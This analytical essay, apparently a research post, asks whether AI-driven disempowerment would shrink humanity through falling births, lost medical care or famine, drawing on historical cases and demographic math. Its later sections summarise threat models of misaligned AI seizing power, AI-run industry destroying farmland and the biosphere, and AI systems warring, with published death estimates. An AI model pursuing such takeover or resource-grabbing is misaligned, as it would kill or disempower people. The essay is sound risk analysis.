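Poor services still shorten lives. The US Government Accountability Office found that in 2017 the Indian Health Service spent $4,078 per person, about half of what Medicaid, the public insurance for poorer Americans, spent per member. Some patients also have other insurance, which narrows the gap in spending. In 2023, life expectancy was 70.1 years for Native Americans and 78.4 for the country as a whole. Health funding does not explain all of this difference, because most Native Americans no longer live on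 reservations and poverty accounts for part of it.

Dependence on an outside provider can also affect births directly. In 1976, the Accountability Office reported that the Indian Health Service had sterilised 3,406 women in four of its regions over about three years, and that it had often broken the rules on consent.

### Planned shrinkage in New York

In 1976, a year after New York nearly went bankrupt, the city's housing administrator, Roger Starr, proposed "planned shrinkage". The city would concentrate its spending on healthy neighbourhoods, stop services in those that were emptying, and leave the land unused until somebody needed it again. The proposal caused an outcry and was never formally adopted, but the city had already closed fire companies in some of its poorest and most crowded districts.

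Fires destroyed large parts of the South Bronx in those years. In *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), Deborah and Rodrick Wallace blamed the closures for letting fires spread from building to building. They also argued that the resulting displacement broke up communities and helped spread tuberculosis and HIV. The effect of the closures is hard to separate from other causes, because factories were also leaving, white families were moving to the suburbs, and landlords were abandoning buildings or burning them for the insurance.

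The Bronx lost about 303,000 people between 1970 and 1980, a fifth of its population, and some districts lost more than half. Most of them had moved away. By 2020, after heavy public investment in housing and decades of immigration, the borough had 1.47 million residents, almost exactly as many as in 1970. The population recovered because the land became valuable to people again. If machines outbid people for land like this, it could regain its value while the population stayed low.

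### Japan's emptying villages

Rural Japan is losing people mainly because young adults leave and too few children are born to replace the old. A 2019 government survey of settlements in depopulated areas found that in nearly a third of them, about 20,000, at least half of the residents were 65 or over.

Yubari, a coal town on the northern island of Hokkaido, lost its main industry when Japan switched from coal to oil. Its population fell from about 117,000 in 1960 to 7,300 in 2020. The city went bankrupt in 2007, merged its schools, and replaced its 171-bed hospital with a 19-bed clinic. Hiroyuki Morita, a doctor who worked at the clinic, reported that death rates, adjusted for the town's ageing population, did not rise after the hospital closed. Death rates from such a small town are unreliable, and patients could still travel to hospitals in Sapporo. Still, the case is a reason not to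 assume that every hospital closure kills many people.

When people leave a village for a city, the world's population falls only if they then have fewer children or die younger. In 2023, women in Tokyo averaged 0.99 children, compared with 1.20 for all of Japan, so moving there might lower births. However, people who want a career and few children may be more likely to move to Tokyo. Rural Akita's rate was also below the national average, at 1.10.

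### Palestinian refugee camps

Populations can also grow rapidly under deprivation and confinement. About 750,000 Palestinians were refugees when UNRWA, the UN agency responsible for them, began work in 1950. About 5.9 million are now registered with it, and roughly a third of them live in 58 camps. Many camps are crowded and poor, and Lebanese law has long kept refugees out of many professions.

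The registers overstate the growth because refugees who emigrate can stay on them. UNRWA had more than 450,000 people registered in Lebanon in 2017, but a census that year found only about 174,000 in the camps and other Palestinian settlements. The growth is clearer in Gaza, where the population rose from roughly a quarter of a million after the 1948 war to about 2.2 million in 2023. Around 70% of the people there in 2023 were registered refugees.

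Gaza's population grew because women had many children and most of them survived. Fertility was above seven children per woman in the early 1990s and just under four in the late 2010s. UNRWA ran clinics, vaccinated children and provided schools, and infant mortality among refugees in Gaza fell from 127 per 1,000 births in 1960 to about 20 in 2008. Border restrictions also made it hard to leave. Gaza's residents lost control over much of their economy and movement, but outside agencies continued to supply what children needed to survive.

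The war that began in October 2023 reversed this growth. The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics estimated that Gaza's population fell by about 6% in the first fifteen months, partly because about 100,000 people left. Israel's foreign ministry rejected the estimate. In August 2025, after months of restricted deliveries, the international body that classifies food crises confirmed famine in part of the territory. Gaza shows how quickly an enclave can be in danger when supplies stop, although the cause there was war rather than gradual neglect.

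### Why some enclaves grow and others shrink

| Place and period | Emigration | Births | Supply from outside | Change in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Americans, 1900–1950 | Limited for most of the period | High | Poor but continuing | Up about 45% |
| The Bronx, 1970–1980 | Very heavy | More than deaths | Partly withdrawn | Down 21% |
| Yubari, 1960–2020 | Very heavy | Fell far below deaths | Reduced but continuing | Down 94% |
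| Gaza, 1950–2023 | Restricted for much of the period | Very high | Extensive aid and health care | About nine times larger |

In the two places that shrank, most of the decline came from people moving somewhere better. Enclave residents might not be able to do this in the AI scenario, since productive regions would have no jobs for them and might be too expensive to live in. The enclave's population would then depend on its births and deaths. Disease would reduce the population most if it killed girls before they could have children, as new infections did among Native Americans before 1900.

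By the earlier formula for the net reproduction rate, a comfortable enclave can lose population while one with much worse living conditions does not. In a harsh enclave where women average three children and only 70% of girls survive to have their own, the rate is 3 × 0.488 × 0.70 = 1.02, so the population roughly holds steady. In a comfortable enclave where women average 1.5 children and 98% of girls survive, the rate is 0.72 and the population halves about every 63 years.

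We don't know which kind of enclave AI would produce. Gaza's high birth rate came from a society with strong families and, for most of the period, few opportunities for women to work. People displaced from today's rich cities would probably keep having few children, at least at first. If contraception and girls' schools were among the services that disappeared, births might rise again as more children died.

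### How small groups can die out by chance

A large population with enough births is unlikely to die out by chance, because families with more children than average make up for those with fewer. A very small isolated group may die out this way. For example, if it has only three women and they all happen to have only sons, there will be no mothers for the next generation.

Mathematicians study this with branching processes, in which each individual in one generation has a random number of offspring in the next. Suppose women have an average of one daughter who grows up. If the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for such random counts, the chance that a woman has no such daughter is e^(−1), or about 37%.

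Her line can also end later. If q is the chance that a line has ended by a given generation, the chance that it has ended by the next is e^(m(q − 1)), where m is the average number of daughters per woman. Starting from q = 0 with m = 1, the chance is 37% after one generation, 53% after two and 84% after ten. A group of ten unrelated women dies out only if all ten lines end, so the chance of that within ten generations is 0.84^10.

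| Women at the start | Chance of dying out within ten generations, one daughter each on average | The same, 0.8 daughters each on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 10 | 18% | 68% |
| 100 | About 1 in 30 million | 2% |

Ten generations is about 300 years. The calculation assumes that fathers are always available and that nobody joins or leaves. It also leaves out epidemics and bad harvests, which hit everyone at once and would make small groups more fragile than the table suggests.

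If women had an average of 0.8 daughters each, a group that started with 100 women would probably still exist after 300 years, but only about 11 women would be left on average. A group in long-term decline will eventually die out, and chance mainly affects when. Small communities often end because people leave. The last 36 residents of St Kilda, a remote group of Scottish islands, asked the government to evacuate them in 1930.

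### The claim that 2.7 children are needed

Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (*PLOS ONE*) that women need to average more than about 2.7 children to avoid extinction, well above the usual replacement level of 2.1. In their model, a branching process with both sexes, each woman has a random number of children, each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and nobody dies young. A line ends when a generation has no males or no females. The threshold falls if more girls than boys are born.

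The paper's simulations do not support a strict threshold at 2.7. The paper says extinction is certain with an average of 2.1 children, yet 6 of its 100 simulated lines survived and kept growing. We should expect this, because when nobody dies young and half of all children are girls, an average of 2.1 children means 1.05 daughters, so any line that gets through its first few generations tends to grow.

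The figure of 2.7 follows from a stricter assumption, that a woman's daughters can have children only if she also has at least one son. If she averages b children, she has b/2 daughters on average, and the chance of at least one son is 1 − e^(−b/2). Her line can last only if (b/2) × (1 − e^(−b/2)) is greater than 1. At b = 2.7, this is 1.35 × 0.74, which is almost exactly 1. In a real town, a woman without brothers can marry a man from another family, so this condition would not apply.

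Cuaresma and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is not an immediate issue for countries with large populations. They conclude that nearly all family lines in these countries eventually end. This can happen while the population stays the same size, because the surviving lines grow to replace those that end.

The same applies to a world of scattered enclaves. Suppose 5,000 women lived in 500 isolated groups of ten and averaged one daughter each. After ten generations, about 90 of the groups would have died out by chance, but the other 410 would average about 12 women each, and the expected total would still be 5,000. Chance could wipe out humanity only if something else, such as low births everywhere or the failure of a supplier they all depended on, first made nearly every group very small.

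## Whether slow decline is more likely than famine

A famine could be less likely than a slow decline and still kill more people if it happened. A fall in births kills nobody, but it could leave the population smaller a century later than a famine that killed hundreds of millions would. The likelihood of each, the deaths it would cause and the lasting fall in population are therefore separate questions.

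### How people lose access to food

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people can starve even when food is plentiful nearby. A person can legally get food by growing it, selling something else to buy it, working for it, or receiving it from relatives or the state. Sen called what a person could obtain in these ways their entitlement. A famine begins when many people's entitlements collapse at once, whether or not the harvest has failed.

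Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. He calculated that Bengal's food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But the price of rice nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943, while farm labourers' wages rose much less. Some historians think the harvest was worse than the official statistics showed. Even so, landless labourers died in large numbers, while people who owned rice fields mostly survived.

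If AI took over most work, people without farmland or capital could no longer trade or work for food. They would depend on relatives, who would often be just as poor, or on the state. Someone who loses her wage today can look for another job, borrow money or claim benefits, but if a single public payment were everyone's only income, one decision to stop it could leave a whole country unable to buy food in the same month.

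Alex de Waal, a famine researcher at the World Peace Foundation, puts more weight on politics, arguing that modern famines happen mostly because governments and armies seize food, destroy it or block its delivery. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) supports this, reporting that most famines of the last 150 years accompanied wars, that drought rarely caused one alone, and that population growth was not a factor. If the same causes apply in future, losing economic importance would not make people starve unless somebody was also fighting a war or willing to let them starve.

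### Deaths from famine and deaths from neglect

Famine now kills far fewer people than it used to. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts fewer than 9 million famine deaths between 1970 and 2022, about 6% of the number in the previous hundred years. That is roughly 170,000 a year, or about one in 300 deaths worldwide. Famine deaths have risen again in the last few years. Since 2024, the international body that classifies food crises has confirmed famine in parts of Sudan and in Gaza, both during wars.

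Our World in Data, which publishes research on global living conditions, thinks that catastrophic famines like those of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries are unlikely to return, though it agrees with de Waal that much depends on war. Higher incomes, better transport, larger harvests and more responsive governments helped reduce famine. An economy run by AI would probably still have good transport and large harvests, but people could lose their incomes and their influence over governments.

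Ordinary deprivation already kills many more people than famine does. About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, compared with 3 to 5 million famine deaths at all ages since 1990. The two causes overlap, because the World Health Organization links nearly half of deaths under five to undernutrition. Most of these children lived in countries without famine.

In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Dreze and Sen compared India's yearly death rate of 12 per 1,000 people with China's rate of 7. In India's population of about 780 million, the difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year. Every eight years or so, India lost more people to its higher normal death rate than China had lost in its great famine of 1958–61. India's population was still growing by about 2% a year, which shows that slow deprivation can kill more people than the largest famine on record without reducing the population.

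### Why food might outlast medicine

A government that wanted to spend less on people it did not need would save much more by cutting medical care than by cutting food. Supplying one person with 2,100 kilocalories a day takes about 225 kilograms of wheat a year, which costs about $56 at $250 a tonne. Enough for everyone on Earth would cost about $460 billion, less than half of one percent of the world's yearly output. A real diet costs several times more, because it includes other foods and has to be processed and delivered, but that is still far less than the $15,000 or more per person that the United States spends on health care each year.

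Food needs much more land than medicine, since hospitals and drug factories occupy very little. Growing 225 kilograms of wheat a year for each person would take about 640 square metres per person at a yield of 3.5 tonnes per hectare, or about a third of the world's present cropland in total. If land became scarce before money did, as Duvenaud thinks it might, food could become harder to get than medicine.

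Farmland could be vulnerable because solar farms could bring in more revenue per hectare than crops. A hectare of solar farm might generate 700 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $21,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour, while the wheat from the same hectare would sell for about $900. The difference in profit is smaller because building a solar farm costs much more than planting wheat. Farmers still mostly grow crops because meeting present demand for electricity would not take much land. Solar farms on about 3% of the world's cropland could generate all the electricity the world is expected to use in 2030. If demand then doubled five times, meeting it this way would take nearly all the world's cropland, although builders would presumably use deserts and other energy sources too.

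### Whether hunger provokes a response

Sen observed that no major famine had occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Newspapers report hunger, voters get angry about it, and a government that wants to stay in office sends food. India has had serious food crises since independence, but none comparable to the Bengal famine of 1943. Its chronic undernutrition was less newsworthy and did not threaten governments in the same way. This is a reason to expect slow routes to a smaller population to continue for longer than a famine would, at least where rulers still depend on public approval.

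Mass hunger can also go unnoticed. *Famine in China, 1958-61* (1984) estimates that the famine caused almost 30 million premature deaths, yet the outside world hardly recognised it at the time. China had no free press, and local officials had good reasons to report success.

A shortage of food did not make China's Great Famine inevitable when it began. According to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010), food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed for subsistence. Regions that produced more food per person that year had higher famine mortality, the reverse of the usual pattern. The paper attributes this to central planners, who could not easily gather and act on new information when production fell, and so took too much grain from the wrong places. *Famine in China, 1958-61* puts more emphasis on a fall in grain output of more than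 25% in 1960–61. Both could be right, since the surplus existed in 1959 and output kept falling afterwards.

Capable AI would make such mistakes easier to avoid, because a government could use it to track harvests and prices village by village. But this information would save people only if those who had it wanted to act on it, and a government could also use AI to suppress reports of hunger.

### How a slow decline could end in famine

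Famine can develop much faster than a government can restore lost income, deliveries or land. A person without any food usually dies within about two months, and the world stores only a few months' supply of grain. People who suddenly lost their income, deliveries or land would therefore have far less time to respond than after a hospital closure. A gradual decline could make such a sudden loss more likely or more deadly.

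A shrinking population can become safer from famine or more exposed to it, depending on how much land it can still farm. Suppose an enclave has a million people, and its farms feed 600,000 while deliveries feed the other 400,000. If the deliveries stopped, 40% of the food would be missing. Over sixty years, low births reduce the population to 500,000. If the residents have kept their land and can still farm it, they no longer need deliveries. But if industry has taken most of the land and few young people are left to work the rest, the farms might feed only 200,000, and 60% of the food would be missing if deliveries stopped.

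Losing medical services would make any food shortage deadlier. Infections usually kill more people in a famine than starvation does, because hungry people are weaker and crowd together in search of food. Typhus and dysentery were among the main causes of death in the Irish famine of the 1840s, as were malaria and cholera in the Bengal famine. Antibiotics, vaccines and clean water help explain why recent famines have killed fewer people. An enclave that had already lost its clinic and waterworks would have none of this protection.

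These processes would also be hard to separate in death statistics. If a child died of measles after weeks of poor meals, officials might record the cause as disease, although enough food or a vaccine would have saved her.

### How populations recover from famine

In their 1985 article *Famines in Historical Perspective*, the demographers Susan Watkins and Jane Menken simulated populations before and after a famine and found that growing populations usually recovered quickly. Famines would have had to be much more frequent and severe than those on record to keep human numbers stable over the long run. High death rates in ordinary years, combined with limits on births, were a more plausible explanation for slow population growth in the past.

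Our World in Data's *Do famines curb population growth?* (2018) similarly concludes that famines have changed overall population trends very little, if at all. In China, the clearest example, the official population fell from 672 million at the end of 1959 to 659 million at the end of 1961, then returned to 673 million within a year. Births dropped sharply during the famine and rebounded when it ended.

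These recoveries happened in populations with high birth rates. A population growing by 1% a year can replace a tenth of its people in about a decade, but much of the world no longer grows that fast, and many countries would shrink without immigration. If a population is already falling by 1% a year, a famine that kills a tenth of it causes about ten years' worth of decline at once, and the population then keeps falling from that lower level.

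Disempowerment could also remove one of the economic reasons populations recover from disasters. In farming societies, survivors often had more land each and earned higher wages because workers were scarce, so young people could afford to marry earlier and have more children. If machines did the work, a shortage of people would not raise wages, and the owners of industry might take the empty land before the survivors could use it.

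### Ireland after 1845

Ireland's population did not recover from its famine. Potato blight, a plant disease, destroyed much of the crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. About a million people died over the next few years, and a million or more emigrated. The population fell from 8.2 million in 1841 to 6.6 million in 1851.

Ireland's population then kept falling for decades without another famine on that scale. By 1911, it was 4.4 million, and more than half of the decline since 1841 had come after the famine. About four million people left between 1851 and 1911, many of them to join relatives in America. Those who remained tended to marry later or not at all. In 1911, about a quarter of women in their late forties and early fifties had never married, roughly twice the share before the famine. Married couples still had large families, and births exceeded deaths, but not by enough to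 replace the people who left.

| Period | Change in Ireland's population | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1851 | Down 1.6 million | Famine deaths and emigration |
| 1851–1911 | Down 2.2 million | Emigration, with fewer marriages limiting births |

The famine contributed to the later decline by changing who held the land. From June 1847, the law denied public relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, so hungry families had to choose between food and their farms. Landlords also evicted many tenants. The number of very small farms fell by more than half within a decade, and families increasingly passed the whole farm to one son. Siblings without land often had to emigrate or stay single. Some of this would have happened anyway, because many people were already leaving before 1845.

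Ireland also shows that food aid may not continue even when it is cheap. In the summer of 1847, government soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. The programme worked, but the government closed it that autumn and left local taxpayers to pay for relief, although the famine lasted years longer.

The island of Ireland now has about seven million people, still fewer than in 1841. Famine deaths account for only part of that decline. If people in an AI economy had nowhere to emigrate, a similar loss of land would cause fewer of them to leave, but it could still prevent young people from starting families.

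### Estimates of deaths in an AI takeover

Nobody seems to have published a probability for a famine caused by disempowerment. The nearest estimates concern a takeover in which misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if this happened, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He describes these as low-effort guesses on a very speculative subject.

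| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction | Greenblatt's wider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself, or attempts at one | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average in that case |
| AI that wants to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
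| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The overall average combines two kinds of outcome. In a quarter of cases, everyone dies, which contributes 25 percentage points. In the other three quarters, about 35% of people die on average, which adds roughly another 25 points.

The largest cause in these estimates is industrial expansion, in which AI-run industry grows until it competes with people for land, energy and a habitable environment. Greenblatt expects that an AI with no reason to protect people would eventually kill them all this way, for instance by boiling the oceans or dismantling the living world for energy and materials. Famine might kill many people first, but he does not estimate how many.

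He also thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources that AI could eventually use. He puts the chance that AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people at about 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. It might not be enough if the AI were very impatient, if several AI systems were racing each other, or if the AI never got round to protecting anyone.

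Greenblatt notes that AI could destroy the biosphere while keeping humans alive in a shelter. This would be the most extreme form of enclave, because the residents could not grow food outside and their supplier would decide how many of them to support.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument that an AI would gain little by killing people. He was commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a blog post arguing that a truly indifferent AI would destroy humanity. He guesses that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on honouring gods they do not believe in. He still thinks a takeover would have something like a 50% chance of killing billions, most likely because of conflict between AI systems. A delay of a few days would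 hardly matter to the machine economy as a whole, but it could decide a war, and the side that stopped to protect people might lose.

This fits the history of famines, which have most often happened during wars. It also suggests that peace between powerful AI systems might matter more to human survival than how much those systems cared about people.

Others think these estimates are too optimistic. The blog post argues that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as making it fully trustworthy. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that AI would care at no more than 10–15%, and attributes most of that to possible trade with aliens who want humans kept alive.

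An average of 50% could also mean either that half of humanity would almost certainly die or that there was an even chance of everyone or nobody dying. There are reasons to expect something closer to the second. People would fight back if machines started to destroy their environment, and an AI that faced resistance might kill everyone rather than leave enemies behind. Armies, hospitals and power grids also keep deaths low while they work, but deaths can rise steeply once they fail. On this view, it would be unusual for about half of humanity to die, whereas in a slow decline the population would pass through every size on its way down.

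### Why these estimates do not cover slow decline

Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power that AI gains through payment or trade with people, as long as the AI mostly keeps its side of the deal. In gradual disempowerment, people hand over much of their power this way, by hiring machines and buying their services. Humanity could therefore become fully disempowered without this counting as a takeover in his estimates.

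His average also counts deaths among people alive at the time, so births that never happen do not affect it. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. Low birth rates alone would probably not cause extinction that quickly. If fertility stayed at 1.2 children per woman, the population would halve about every 39 years, and a world of 8 billion would still have nearly 40 million people after 300 years.

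He also excludes cases in which humans make an informed decision to die out, so a population that knowingly chose to have no children could disappear without adding to his 25%. It is less clear whether people who stayed childless because of their AI companions would have made an informed choice.

Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* gives his own estimate of how many people a misaligned AI would kill. He similarly excludes cases in which the AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan and then does not continue human civilisation. The human population would fall to zero in those cases without anyone dying early.

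*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, includes a scenario of mass starvation after farmland becomes solar farms, but does not cover slow decline through infertility or falling births. They say they left this out because sudden deaths are arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise if the omission is a mistake. They give no probability for the starvation scenario.

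### A gradual cause with a rapid effect

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch puts a 44% chance on human extinction through the gradual automation of industry beginning between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. Automated industries would become able to sustain an economy without people, and pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of these would then kill everyone. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, he puts a separate 35% chance on a sudden loss of control over AI.

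In this forecast, a gradual process leads to rapid deaths. If 8.5 billion people died between 2030 and 2050, there would be about 425 million deaths a year, nearly seven times as many as now. Falling births could not produce this result, because even if nobody had a child after 2030, about seven billion people would still be alive in 2050 at normal death rates. Critch's 44% is therefore an estimate of mass death, probably including famine, rather than of slow depopulation.

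It is also far higher than most forecasts. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch expects the process to go so far because a growing and powerful share of people would accept it. He proposes strengthening industries that care for people, especially health care, because their companies would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. A commenter asks how people could preserve such industries without economic, political or military power. If Critch's proposal worked, it would protect people against losing medical care as well as famine.

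### Forecasts of population decline

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, comes closest to asking about depopulation. In spring 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records. The researchers asked both groups how likely AI was to reduce the population to less than half its 2023 level by 2100 without causing extinction. The worried group's median answer was 5%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

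None of the questions concerned falling births or a slow decline. The forecast's date rules out most slow routes anyway. Half of the 2023 population is about 4 billion, and even the UN's low-birth projection puts the population at 7 billion in 2100. For the forecast to come true, something would have to kill billions of people or stop most births very soon.

The two groups disagreed less about longer periods. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one severe harm within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These harms included extinction, a halving of the population and very low wellbeing, so neither figure is the probability of population decline alone.

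The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 in the worried group. If world fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, there will be fewer than 10 million births a year by 2450, down from more than 130 million now. If the sceptics are also right about the date, the human population will have shrunk to a small fraction of its present size before AI takes over.

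One sceptic wondered why an AI that could live forever would hurry to kill people when it could gradually sterilise them. A moderator replied that an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would lose some with every year it waited, and that people might build a rival in the meantime. Rosenberg and colleagues printed the exchange as an example of the discussion, but did not ask anyone for the probability of this slower route.

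The forecasts are also more than three years old and come from only 22 people, so small differences between them mean little.

### Which assumptions favour each outcome

| Assumption | Most likely route to a smaller population |
|---|---|
| People keep a secure income and their votes | Falling births, with little change in death rates |
| Owners and officials cut costs, but farmland stays in use | Loss of medical care, with deaths spread over decades |
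| Nearly everyone depends on one payment or supplier | Famine if it fails |
| AI-run industry grows very fast and nobody limits its use of land | Famine, pollution or both |
| Powerful AI systems or states go to war | Famine and direct killing |
| AI progress stalls | Falling births, as in existing projections |

A slow decline is more likely than famine overall, mainly because world fertility is already close to or below replacement and would only have to stay low. Much of that decline would have causes other than AI. If we count only the decline that disempowerment causes, slow routes still seem more likely as long as people keep some income and farmland stays in use, because food is cheap and cutting medical care saves more money than cutting food. But this judgement rests on reasoning about incentives, and there is no record of disempowered populations to test it against.

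Famine would probably kill more people in any given year than slow decline would. It could also kill more in total if machines took over farmland across the world, because no unaffected country would be left to send food. In a milder future, poor medical care could kill more people over several decades than a regional famine would.

Falling births are the most likely cause of a lasting reduction in the human population. A famine would also have a lasting effect if the population was already shrinking, or if the survivors lost their land as Irish smallholders did.

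Whether slow decline is more likely than famine depends heavily on how fast industry grows. World electricity demand has recently grown by about 3.5% a year, which doubles it every twenty years. At that rate, it would take a century to reach the five doublings that would let solar farms fill nearly all cropland. In that time, fertility of 1.66 could roughly halve the population, and people could see the loss of farmland coming. If demand doubled every five years, the same growth would take 25 years, too little time for falling births to reduce the population much. If it doubled every month, as in Hanson's faster scenarios, farmland could be gone within half a year, and most of the people who depended on it would still be alive when the food ran out.
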